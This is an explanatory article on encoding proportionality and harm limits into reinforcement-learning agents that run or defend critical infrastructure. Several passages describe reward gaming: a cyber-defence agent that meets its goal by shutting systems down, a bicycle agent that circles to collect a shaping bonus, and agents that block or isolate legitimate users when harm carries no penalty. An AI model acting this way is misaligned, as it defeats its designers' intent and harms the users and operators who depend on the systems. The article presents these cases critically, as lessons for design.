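# Ethical and Proportionality Constraints in Reinforcement Learning for Critical Infrastructure

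## How reinforcement learning trains an infrastructure agent

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Engineers apply the method to critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems, cooling plants, industrial processes and the computer networks that control them. Some agents run the equipment, and others defend its network against attack. Both kinds can do harm by acting too strongly, for instance by disconnecting legitimate users, or by acting alone when a person should decide. A norm against such harm affects the agent only once someone writes it into the mathematics of training.

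### States, actions and rewards

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane used to control chiller plants at two real sites. A chiller plant makes cold water for a large building's air conditioning. Every five minutes, the agent reads the plant's state, which consists of 50 measurements such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are on. It then picks an action, a list of 12 entries that sets target values for the equipment and turns machines on or off. The reward is the negative of the plant's energy use over the next five minutes, so using less energy means more reward.

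The rule that turns a state into an action is the policy, written π(a | s): the probability of taking action a in state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, each weighted by how far off it lies:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much future losses count in training. A loss of 100 units that occurs 50 steps from now counts as about 60 units today if γ = 0.99, but only about half a unit if γ = 0.9. Training with the lower value will produce a policy that almost ignores the loss.

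A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states, actions, rewards, discount factor and probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving from one state to the next. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) sets out this standard model for network defence. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Process engineers tend to write the same model with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a process whose state is its temperature and concentration. Choosing "high coolant flow" lowers the temperature with 90% probability and, because of a disturbance, leaves it unchanged with 10%.

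Training repeats a cycle in which the agent acts under its current policy, the training program records the rewards that follow, and an update shifts the policy towards whatever led to higher returns. Some algorithms adjust the policy directly by changing the weights of a neural network so that well-rewarded actions become more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice in this field, works this way and limits how far one update can move the policy. Other algorithms learn an action value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and then pick the action with the best value. The chiller agent uses this second approach. At each step it samples about 100,000 candidate actions, and a set of neural networks predicts the energy use of each. Whatever the algorithm, the agent must sometimes explore by trying an action whose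 result it cannot yet predict well. Exploration is how the agent finds better policies, but on a real plant it could also cause damage.

A chiller's sensors report most of what the agent needs, but an agent defending a network has less complete information. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, model a small industrial site with two water tanks, a controller for each tank, and three supervisory computers from which staff run them. The true state records how far an intruder has got on each computer and whether each tank is working normally or under corrupted settings. The defence agent can't observe this state. It receives only counts of data packets on various parts of the network over the last 30 seconds, which include packets from ordinary operation.

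An MDP with a hidden state is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. In place of the state, the agent uses a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state and is updated with Bayes' rule after each observation. Calculating the belief exactly took too much computation even for this small site, so Le and Stadler approximated it with 500 sampled states. In their tests, the belief-based policy performed nearly as well as one with access to the full state. Policies given only the latest packet count, or only the latest four, did worse.

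### Running the plant and defending its network

The two kinds of agent differ in what they can damage. An agent that runs a plant can directly damage the physical process. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), the state includes generator output, demand, the layout of the grid, and the load on each transmission line as a fraction of its capacity. The agent can disconnect and reconnect lines, rearrange the layout, or shift generation from one place to another. The reward penalises overloads and grid collapse. A bad switching decision can push a line past its thermal limit, which can set off cascading failures and large blackouts. A cooling agent's errors have more local effects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) names overheating and server shutdowns.

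A defence agent does harm by cutting off access. In a 2023 report with the Alan Turing Institute, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defined autonomous cyber defence as systems that protect networks "without direct human tasking" and take "safe, proportionate and effective courses of action". This is difficult because hostile and innocent behaviour look alike. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) traces an intrusion through a small company network while the staff continue working. An administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that the defender cannot tell from an intruder's reconnaissance, and a backup job opens a session on the same server that the attacker is using. Isolating the first compromised web server early would have stopped the attack, but it would also have disconnected everyone using that server. A false block occurs when the agent cuts off a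 legitimate user, connection or process in the belief that it is hostile.

False blocks do more harm in operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes, than in an office. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, says that rebooting a component is usually not acceptable in OT, because many processes run continuously and operators must plan outages days or weeks ahead. It also warns that protection software installed without enough testing could block necessary control actions. It lists "denial of control", in which operators cannot reach the process controls, among the threats to OT systems. A defence agent can also cause this by isolating the wrong part of the network.

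Le and Stadler's agent has only one kind of active response, a reset, which reboots the target and changes its address and credentials. The agent receives a penalty of 2 units for resetting a computer, 3 for resetting a tank's process, and 12 for resetting the whole site. It also receives a penalty of 10 for every 30-second step that a tank stays corrupted. These penalties discourage needless resets, but they are design choices, and Le and Stadler state that their work does not yet consider operational safety.

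An agent that never blocks anyone can also do slower damage by querying operators too often. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with allied agencies, warns that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary downtime, add to operators' mental load and lead them to make errors.

### A water utility with 50 alerts a day

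A hypothetical water utility illustrates these choices. Its defence agent receives 50 alerts a day, each about one connection. Of these, 40 have a 2% chance of being an attack, 8 have a 20% chance and 2 have a 90% chance. An attack that gets through carries a penalty of 100 units. For each alert, the agent can watch the connection, slow it, block it, isolate the control segment (the part of the network that holds the pump and valve controllers), or ask an operator.

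| Alerts a day | Chance of attack | Expected attacks | Expected legitimate connections | Expected loss per alert if the agent only watches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 2% | 0.8 | 39.2 | 2 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 6.4 | 20 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 90 |
| 50 in all | | 4.2 | 45.8 | |

(Four attacks a day is a lot for one utility. The rate keeps the arithmetic easy.)

If the agent only watches, it loses an average of 420 units a day. If it blocks everything, and blocks always work, it loses nothing to attacks but cuts off about 46 legitimate connections. Most of those false blocks come from the weakest alerts, where the agent blocks 49 legitimate connections for every attack it stops. It blocks four for every attack stopped when alerts have a 20% chance of being real, and one for every nine attacks stopped when they have a 90% chance.

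If the reward contains only the 100-unit loss, blocking everything is an optimal policy because false blocks carry no penalty. Isolating the control segment all day might score just as well. In a similar example from CSET, an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems can succeed by turning them off.

Reinforcement learning is useful here because the agent's actions affect what happens next. If each alert could be handled independently, a table of thresholds would be enough. But slowing a connection gives time to see what it does, isolating the control segment may leave staff unable to monitor the pumps for hours, and each question to an operator uses up attention that a later, stronger alert may need.

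A norm can enter this set-up in four places:

- **The reward.** Each false block subtracts some number of units, so the agent blocks only where it expects to gain more than that.
- **A separate limit.** The utility puts a ceiling on the expected number of false blocks, which the policy must respect however much reward it gives up (the formal model is a constrained Markov decision process).
- **The set of permitted actions.** The designers remove "isolate the control segment" from the agent's options, in all states or in some.
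- **The choice of who decides.** For some decisions the agent must escalate, which means passing the matter to an operator instead of acting alone.

Bloor and colleagues formulate a general control problem that includes the first three of these but has no term for letting someone else decide. The policy minimises expected total cost. Each control must belong to a set U(x) that depends on the current state x, much as a valve can open only so far. At each time step t, the state must also stay within an acceptable set Xₜ with high probability, P[xₜ ∈ Xₜ] ≥ 1 − δₜ, where δₜ is the tolerated chance of failure.

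Real systems combine these methods. The chiller agent of Luo and colleagues has fixed bounds on its actions and a reward based on energy use. It discards any action that it predicts would break one of 24 further limits on sensor readings. The building's management system then checks the remaining actions and can change one before it reaches the equipment. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the agent also hands control back to the existing controller when it has no safe action available. This resembles escalation, but the existing controller follows fixed rules, and no person need be involved.

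### Simulators, emulators and live plants

Most infrastructure agents are trained away from the plant, partly because exploration involves making mistakes that would otherwise happen on the working system. NIST says of hardware and software changes in general that live operational systems "should never be used for testing". A defence agent also needs attacks to practise on, and training it on the working plant would require someone to attack that plant.

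The other reason to train in a simulator, a program that computes the next state and observation from a mathematical model, is speed. In the study by Le and Stadler, one training run takes 500 rounds of 100 episodes, with 100 steps in each episode, for a total of 5 million steps. A simulator runs them in about an hour on a laptop-class processor. On the actual network, at 30 seconds a step, the same run would take nearly five years.

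A simulator is only as accurate as its model, so it helps to use an emulator as well. An emulator runs real software on virtual machines or containers that copy the target network, so logins, services and attack tools behave much as they would on site. It is slow because it runs in close to real time. Le and Stadler attacked an emulated copy of the site for 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, or about 14 days, and recorded the traffic. They built the simulator's observations from those records, trained the policies in the simulator, and evaluated them in the emulator, where testing one policy against one type of attacker took about 17 hours. As they had expected, the belief-based policy performed somewhat worse in the emulator than in simulation.

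Measuring how traffic depends on every combination of system state and defensive action would have required around 100 million observations, or about 95 years of data at 30 seconds each. With only 14 days of data, the simulator was simplified so that traffic depends only on the attacker's action. As a result, rebooting a controller doesn't affect the traffic that the agent sees. This simplification is reasonable for teaching the agent to spot intruders, but less suitable for teaching it to notice what its own resets disrupt.

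Hicks and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists, describe two ways training can differ from reality. The simulated network, users and attackers may not match the real ones, or the designers may have translated the defence problem into the wrong states, actions and rewards. They stress that an agent trained in a simulator without legitimate users may learn to defend well while badly disrupting normal traffic. In a simulated water utility where no engineer ever logs on, for example, the agent cannot make a false block, so a penalty or limit on false blocks would have no effect.

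It is uncertain how much of its performance an agent keeps when it leaves the simulator. Du and Kiekintveld cite an early test of CybORG, a widely used simulator for network defence, in which policies succeeded only 66% of the time after transfer to the matching emulator. They instead train their agent in an emulated network of eight hosts with scripted users, without a separate simulator. Three days at five seconds per step gives roughly 52,000 steps, about a hundredth of what the simulator above delivered in an hour, so the agent also learns a model of the network and does most of its practice in that model. They call this training in an "operational network", but the network had no real users or attackers. CSET found no operational deployment of autonomous cyber defence in 2023. Hicks and colleagues mention a British defence research programme that moved an agent from a simulator to a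 system of virtual machines and hardware, which had some success but took a great deal of engineering.

*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in supercomputers, proposes moving a plant-operating agent from simulation to real equipment in stages. Developers first train the agent and build safety checks in simulation, then test with real control hardware. Next, the agent runs in "shadow mode", in which it reads live data and computes decisions that the plant logs but does not carry out, so that operators can compare them with what the existing controller did. The agent begins to act only after this stage.

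Luo and colleagues trained the chiller agent without a simulator. They started with records of the plant under other control, then retrained the agent every day on all the data collected so far. The agent also took some exploratory actions on the running plant to make those data more informative, and each action went through the building's safety checks before reaching the machinery. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the agent as trained offline because exploring a live building is expensive and unsafe, but that description fits only the initial training.

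## What proportionality demands of an agent

A utility that wants its agent not to act too strongly needs a standard for "too strongly". Courts have such a standard in proportionality, which requires that a measure do no harm out of scale with its benefit. They mostly use it to review what governments do to individuals. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), for example, the UK Supreme Court reviewed sanctions that froze a businessman's assets worldwide after Russia invaded Ukraine. Under the court's four-stage test, the aim must be important enough to justify limiting a right, the measure must be rationally connected to that aim, there must have been no less intrusive measure available, and the outcome must strike a fair balance between the individual and the community.

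A water utility easily passes the first stage, since keeping intruders away from the pumps is plainly important. The other three stages, usually called suitability, necessity and balancing, can distinguish between an agent's possible actions.

### The three tests

Robert Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, illustrates each test with a decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. A measure fails the suitability test if it does harm without advancing its aim. German law once required people who wanted only a falconry licence to pass a shooting examination. The court struck the rule down because the examination did not make people better falconers. A defence agent fails the same test if it blocks an address the attacker has already abandoned.

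Many measures do only a little good. In *Shvidler*, the UK Supreme Court worked on the basis that the combined effect of many sanctions counts, as long as the government can show that the challenged one plausibly contributes to it. On that approach, blocking an address that an attacker could replace within minutes may still be suitable as one of many blocks that together slow the attack.

When two measures serve the aim about equally well, necessity requires the less intrusive one. Germany banned Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses made of puffed rice because shoppers might take them for chocolate. The court held that a label would have protected shoppers just as effectively, so the ban was disproportionate.

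Balancing deals with the harm that remains. Under Alexy's rule, the greater the damage to one interest, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He expresses the comparison as a ratio:

C = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

Here I₁ is how seriously the measure would damage the first interest, and I₂ is how seriously forgoing the measure would damage the second. A is the general importance of each interest, and R is the reliability of the evidence on each side. Alexy grades seriousness as light, moderate or serious, and suggests scoring these as 1, 2 and 4. If C is above 1, the first interest prevails. If it is below 1, the second does. If it is exactly 1, the decision-maker may favour either interest.

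Alexy's example is a satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay 12,000 marks in damages, which the constitutional court regarded as a serious interference with free expression. The first insult, in its humorous context, did the officer moderate harm at most. With the other terms equal, C is 4/2 = 2, so free expression takes priority. The second insult did serious harm, so C is 4/4 = 1, and the constitutional court let that part of the award stand. Petersen argues in *Alexy and the "German" Model of Proportionality* that Alexy's reconstruction of the German case law is only partly accurate, so it is safer to treat the formula as a proposal for how to reason than as a description of what judges do.

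### How a sum can fail the necessity test

One of the water utility's two daily alerts with a 90% chance of attack shows where a reward and a legal test can part ways. As before, watching the connection leaves an expected loss of 90. The earlier arithmetic assumed that a block always works. Suppose now that it leaves some loss, and that each response also does some harm to legitimate users:

| Response | Expected loss from attack | Harm to legitimate users | Sum |
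| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Slow the connection | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Block it | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Isolate the control segment | 0 | 8 | 8 |

An agent trained to minimise the sum of attack loss and harm to users will isolate the segment. Compared with slowing, isolating removes 9 units of attack loss and adds 7 of harm, for a net gain of 2. This choice is efficient, but efficiency depends only on the total, regardless of who bears it. An agent trained to disturb its surroundings as little as possible would instead watch, because watching does no harm to users, and would allow an expected loss of 90.

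Necessity gives a third answer if the utility can say how much attack loss it will accept. Suppose the limit is 10. Slowing, blocking and isolating all keep the loss within that limit, and slowing does the least harm, so necessity requires slowing. Isolating does eight times as much harm as slowing, for extra protection the utility has said it doesn't need.

Whether a summed objective passes the test depends on the test's wording. On Alexy's wording, only equally suitable measures compete, and slowing is less effective than isolating. A summed objective always passes that version, because the less harmful of two equally effective measures always has the lower sum. English courts use a looser version. *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*, a judgment in a related sanctions case, sets out Lord Reed's wording, under which the question is whether a less intrusive measure was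 available "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective". The summed objective fails this version because it tolerates some loss of effectiveness.

Balancing would also fail to reveal the problem with isolating, which is that a milder action would have been good enough. Considered alone, isolating passes easily, because it prevents an expected loss of 90 and does harm of 8.

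A designer could also get the agent to slow the connection by giving harm a weight above 4/3, though penalty weights have their own difficulties. Necessity does not require weighting harm to users against attack loss. If every harm figure in the table were multiplied or divided by ten, slowing the connection would still be the least harmful response that meets the level.

### Who sets the acceptable level

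The choice depends on the level of loss the utility will accept. If it will accept a loss of only 8, the necessity test leads to blocking, and if it will accept only 4, the test leads to isolation. A critic can fairly object that setting this level is itself a value judgement. The utility cannot sensibly accept a loss of 9 but reject a loss of 11 without some idea of how much removing the difference would burden users. On this view, the utility already does its balancing when it sets the threshold.

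The people accountable for the utility can set the level openly and in advance, whereas a sum leaves the same question to whatever numbers a designer happened to choose. Courts also divide up this kind of judgement. In *Shvidler* the UK Supreme Court gave ministers wide latitude on whether the foreign-policy aim was important enough and whether milder sanctions would have served it, because ministers have the expertise and are accountable to the public. But it found that ministers had no special claim to judge how the sanctions affected the people under them, and it assessed that evidence itself. In a utility, security staff are well placed to estimate the risk of attack, but they may know much less about how a disconnection affects the people who are cut off.

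On this reply, the level is a value judgement, and the only dispute is over who should make it and when. That seems a good enough answer if whoever sets the level has also seen the harm figures, but it doesn't make the third test redundant. Suppose an alert has a 20% chance of being an attack, so that watching leaves a loss of 20, and the only response that gets below 10 would do 200 units of harm. A rule based on the level alone would still require that response, whereas balancing would rule it out. Alexy similarly objects to replacing balancing with a guaranteed minimum for each right, because a serious infringement would then be lawful for a trivial reason as long as the minimum remained intact.

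A tolerance that looks modest for one alert can also be very loose over a day. Applied to all 50 of the utility's alerts, a tolerance of 10 each would permit an expected loss of 500, more than the 420 it loses by watching everything. The actual loss would be lower. The agent would leave the 40 weakest alerts alone, since each carries an expected loss of 2, and lose 80 a day on them. If slowing stops nine attacks in ten, the other ten alerts would add 34, for a total of 114. Most of that loss comes from alerts the agent didn't respond to, and only a limit on the daily total would constrain it.

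### What the agent has to measure

The harm figures of 1, 4 and 8 are placeholders until someone specifies what counts toward them. The closest legal guidance concerns internet providers. EU net-neutrality rules forbid them to block or slow particular traffic, except for reasons that include protecting the network's security, and then only for as long as necessary. *Guideline on assessing security measures in the context of Article 3(3)* (Vytogiannni and Dekker, 2018) advises national regulators on when the security exception applies. The regulator considers how much risk remains after the measure, how narrowly the provider has aimed it, how long it lasts, how much legitimate traffic it catches, how it affects users, and whether a better alternative exists. It rates each broad factor from "++" to "−−", then reaches an overall view without a formula for combining the ratings.

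One of their two worked examples is a fictitious provider that blocks two ports for all its customers to stop Mirai, malware that takes over home routers and other devices and uses them to flood websites with traffic. The side effects are small, since one of the ports is used only to configure devices. But the assessment finds a permanent block too long and recommends ending it once the threat has passed. In the other example, a provider blocks a network-management protocol for a year. A few business customers may rely on it, so the provider lets them opt out.

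These rules don't govern a utility's internal network, but most of the factors apply there too. Henschke (2022), in *Cybersecurity, Critical Infrastructure, and Ethics*, adds reversibility to the factors to check before choosing an option. Alexy's formula adds the reliability of the evidence. The judges in *Shvidler* likewise require a factual basis robust enough for the severity of the interference, so an agent should need stronger evidence to isolate a network segment than to slow one connection.

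Suppose two of the utility's connections trigger the same alert, for a port scan that has a 20% chance of being an attack. One carries water-pressure and tank readings from a hospital, and the other is the guest Wi-Fi at the utility's offices. The figures below are invented.

| If the agent blocks it | Hospital connection | Guest network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service lost | Warning of low pressure or an empty tank | Web access |
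| People affected | 400 patients, plus staff | 6 visitors |
| Duration | 3 hours, until an engineer restores the link | 10 minutes |
| Reversibility | The link comes back, but harm from a missed warning may be permanent | Complete |
| Strength of evidence | 20% chance of attack | 20% chance of attack |

The two cases match only in the last row. An agent that counts false blocks scores each case as one false block. If it observes the alert but not the purpose of the connection, it can't treat the two cases differently, whatever its reward. Proportionality therefore affects what the agent must observe as well as its reward.

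Alexy's formula separates the cases, at least roughly. Blocking seriously harms the hospital (4) and lightly harms the guests (1), while a successful attack would seriously harm the utility (4). Suppose the evidence has a reliability of 1 for the harm from blocking and ¼ for the harm from the attack, and the interests are equally important in general. For the hospital, C = 4 / (4 × ¼) = 4, so the agent should not block it and should look for a milder response, such as slowing the connection or asking an operator. For the guests, C = 1 / (4 × ¼) = 1, which is a tie, so the agent may block or not.

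Although the last row gives 20% for both alerts, the figure for the hospital link may be less reliable. A detector trained on thousands of office alerts might be well calibrated on the guest Wi-Fi but badly calibrated on the hospital link, where nearly all the traffic is automatic.

Averages can also hide the worst outcomes. Vytogiannni and Dekker describe the usual practice of rating a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, each scored on a five-point scale. Their scheme puts risks with very high impact and low likelihood in a separate category, because multiplication would make them look minor. A missed warning at the hospital might belong in that category.

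### Whether different harms fit on one scale

A reward is a single number, but hours without pressure readings, visitors without Wi-Fi and damage from an intruder are measured in different units. A designer who combines them must decide how much of one is worth how much of another. Many philosophers and judges doubt that anyone can do this rationally. Boot quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who saw "no scale" for measuring different kinds of contribution to the common good. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia compared one such balancing test to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

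Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the same objection when the court upheld California's ban on selling inhumanely raised pork, arguing that judges could not weigh animal welfare against the economic interests of pork producers. Jordan (2024) answers that the objection "says far too much". *Against Incommensurability in the Prop 12 Case and Beyond* (2023), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, points out that nearly all balancing involves values with no common measure, and reads Gorsuch's complaint as being about who should do the weighing. British practice supports this reading, since the majority in *Shvidler* called individual rights and the public interest "incommensurate" and still had to strike a balance.

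Chapman (2013), in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Defeasibility*, argues that one can compare options by the proportion to which each satisfies each value, without converting one value into another. In the 90% alert, slowing achieves 90% of the possible reduction in attack loss and avoids 88% of the worst harm to users. Blocking achieves 94% and avoids 50%, and isolating achieves 100% and avoids none. Slowing looks like the best compromise, and reaching that judgment doesn't require deciding how many blocked users equal one attack. The drawback is that percentages don't show the size of a loss, so losing all of a trivial service scores the same as losing all of a vital one.

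Proportionality is harder to judge for infrastructure because some harms are digital and others physical. Henschke discusses the 2007 cyberattack on Estonia, which disrupted government and banking. Some people called for physical retaliation against Russia, but none followed. Henschke takes this as a sign that people generally regard virtual and physical harms as incommensurable. This is weak evidence, since Estonia and its allies had many other reasons not to attack Russia. The distinction between digital and physical harm is also less sharp for a utility, because blocking a digital connection can leave a tank empty.

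Alexy answers the objection that legal reasoning is not arithmetic by saying that each number in his formula stands for a claim, such as "this interference is serious", which someone must defend with arguments. This works for a court, which hears the arguments afresh in each case. A designer makes the argument once, before training, and the agent then applies the resulting number to 50 alerts a day, including cases the designer never considered. The objection therefore applies more strongly to a reward than to a court's judgment. Designers can at least write down and defend the exchange rates in their reward, or keep some harms out of the sum by using separate limits or ranked objectives.

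### Agents trained to label attacks as proportional

Two 2026 conference papers describe attempts to teach an agent proportionality directly, using the version found in the law of war. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This rule is narrower than the legal tests above because it covers only harm to civilians and civilian objects, and requires only that this harm be weighed against the military advantage. A separate article contains the duty to take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm.

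In *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, Maathuis describes each attack with four features. Injuries, deaths and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is either present or absent. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible states. The agent sees one at random and labels it "proportional" or "disproportional". It receives +10 if the label matches a rule written by experts and −10 if it doesn't. A second version of the task counts psychological harm as part of injury.

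The agent learns by Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each label in each state. Maathuis repeats the task with PPO and SARSA in *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*. SARSA resembles Q-learning but updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next, rather than the best available one. The bottom row of the table gives the score for always answering "proportional", calculated from the number of states with each label in the Q-learning study.

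| Method | Physical harm only | With psychological harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 100% | 100% |
| SARSA | about 44% | about 41% |
| PPO | 100% | 100% |
| Always "proportional" | 63% | 59% |

The perfect scores show that the agents memorised the experts' rule. The Q-learning agent was tested on all 54 states, 34 proportional and 20 disproportional, after training on the same 54. Its table has a separate entry for each state, and both labels start at zero, so the agent would have no basis for choosing between them in a state it had not trained on. PPO also stores a separate set of probabilities for each state. Anyone who has the experts' rule could look up the answers without training an agent.

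Including psychological harm raised the number of disproportional states from 20 to 22, but this change also came from the experts, who wrote the new labels that the agent then learned. The task makes little use of reinforcement learning, because the next state is random whatever label the agent chooses. Maathuis accurately describes the evaluation as measuring the "faithful reproduction of proportionality decisions" and acknowledges possible overfitting. The proposed next steps include replacing the tables with neural networks and using noisy or incomplete information.

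The paper reports an accuracy of 44% for SARSA, which is worse than tossing a coin, but also an average reward of about +48 per episode once learning had settled. An agent that was right in 44% of randomly drawn states would lose 1.2 points per choice on average, so the two figures can't both describe the same policy on the same states. The low accuracy may reflect a fault in the training or testing code more than a weakness of SARSA.

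A better test would withhold some scenarios from training and compare the agent's answers on them with those of several lawyers working independently. It would also need to offer the agent a choice of measures. Both papers fix the harm and the military advantage in advance, so neither tests whether the agent can recognize when a smaller attack would be enough.

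## Penalties for harm in the reward

A penalty puts a price on a harm. The designer takes the task reward r, measures the harm h that an action does, and trains the agent on

r′ = r − w × h

where the weight w is the price of one unit of harm. With the earlier figures for the water utility's 90% alert, the weight determines which response the agent will choose:

| Weight on harm to users | Response with the lowest total |
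| --- | --- |
| Below 1.25 | Isolate the control segment |
| 1.25 to 1.33 | Block |
| 1.33 to 81 | Slow the connection |
| Above 81 | Watch |

A wide range of weights leads to slowing, so a designer who wants that response doesn't need to set the weight precisely. Only a narrow range leads to blocking. If blocking left a loss of 6 instead of 5, no weight would lead to it, because either slowing or isolating would always have a lower total. Some reasonable compromises therefore can't be reached with any fixed weight.

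A penalty also doesn't limit the total number of false blocks. Suppose each false block carries a penalty of 10 units and blocking always stops an attack. Blocking then increases the expected reward whenever the chance of attack is above about 9%, so the agent blocks the ten strongest alerts each day and cuts off 6.6 legitimate connections on average. If a faulty sensor raised the number of alerts with a 20% chance of attack from 8 to 80 a day, the agent would cut off about 64 legitimate connections a day, and this would still be the optimal policy. A penalty above 25 units would reduce false blocks to 0.2 a day in normal conditions, but the agent would then let through the 1.6 attacks expected each day among the alerts with a 20% chance of attack.

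### Two published price lists

CAGE 2 is a simulated company network of 13 machines that researchers often use to train and compare defence agents. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) examines its standard reward, which consists entirely of penalties. The table compares these penalties with those Le and Stadler use for their emulated water-tank site, where a step lasts 30 seconds.

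| What the agent pays for | CAGE 2 | Water-tank site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder on a staff computer, per step | 0.1 | 0.2 once scanned, 1.5 once entered, 3.5 once the intruder has learned to control the tanks |
| Intruder on an enterprise machine or the operational server, per step | 1 | |
| Attack reaches its target | 10 each time the intruder disrupts the operational server | 10 per step for each corrupted tank |
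| Cleaning or resetting one computer | 1 | 2 |
| Resetting one tank's process | | 3 |

These penalties imply how long an intrusion must last to be as bad as the response that would end it. In CAGE 2, restoring a machine is penalized as much as leaving an intruder on a staff computer for ten steps. At the water-tank site, the penalty for a reset (2) is larger than the penalty for one step with an intruder on a computer (1.5) but smaller than the penalty for two, so the agent should respond within a minute if it is sure there is an intruder. Once the intruder can control the tanks, a reset is worthwhile even if it prevents only one step of intrusion.

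The agent sees only packet counts, so it is rarely sure whether a tank's process is corrupted. Le and Stadler compared their learned policies with a simple rule that resets a component when its expected penalty passes a threshold derived from the penalty for a reset. If the threshold equals the reset penalty, the rule resets a tank's process once the chance of corruption exceeds 30%. At that threshold, seven in ten resets would interrupt a healthy tank. The policy that used beliefs had a lower total penalty than the rule against all three simulated attackers, one of which adapted by avoiding recently reset machines. But the total combines penalties for corrupted tanks and resets, so it doesn't show how often the agent interrupted a healthy tank.

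The reset penalty has other limits as a norm against disruption. It is 3 units whether the tank is full or nearly empty. It also applies when a reset is justified, so it penalizes disruption rather than false alarms. Because the model assumes that actions take effect immediately, a reset causes no downtime in the simulator, so only the penalty represents the disruption. Le and Stadler plan to add safety constraints when they move to an industrial testbed.

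Bates and colleagues object to several of the penalties in CAGE 2. An intruder on the operational server incurs the same penalty as one on an ordinary enterprise machine, although the first is much closer to disrupting operations. All staff computers carry the same penalty despite having different weaknesses. They also found no clear justification for the sizes of the numbers in the reward supplied with Yawning Titan, another network-defence simulator. That reward subtracts 10 for isolating a machine, 8 for adding a decoy and 1 for restoring a machine, adds 0.5 for doing nothing, and penalises compromised machines only when an intruder holds more than 30% of the network.

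### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add terms to a reward to help the agent learn faster, too. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may practise for a long time before it receives any signal. Reward shaping adds rewards for progress along the way, but these can encourage the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalising it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

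Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that scores how promising each state is. On moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

It therefore gains when the potential rises and pays when the potential falls. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

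[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the next, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on along the run. After T steps the sum has collapsed, or telescoped, to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the starting state doesn't depend on the policy, and that the other term goes to zero over an infinite run if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies, including which is best, doesn't change. The ranking of actions within a state doesn't change either, because each action value Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in that state.

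For runs that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the usual additional condition that the potential must be zero in every state where a run can end. Otherwise, the last term may depend on what the agent did.

This result matters for norms because shaping of this kind cannot add one. Suppose the utility wants to discourage its agent from isolating the control segment and sets the potential to −10 while the segment is isolated and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The agent isolates the segment, keeps it isolated for one more step, and then reconnects it:

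| Step | Bonus | Discounted to the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate | 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9 | −9 |
| Stay isolated | 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = +1 | +0.9 |
| Reconnect | 0 + 10 = +10 | +8.1 |
| Total | | 0 |

The agent eventually recovers the full penalty for isolating the segment. This is true even if it leaves the segment isolated forever, because it then collects 1 unit a step, which is worth 9 units when discounted to the start. If isolating the segment was the best policy without the penalty, it still is. A designer who watches only the early steps of training might think the norm had worked, because the agent does lose 9 units when it isolates the segment.

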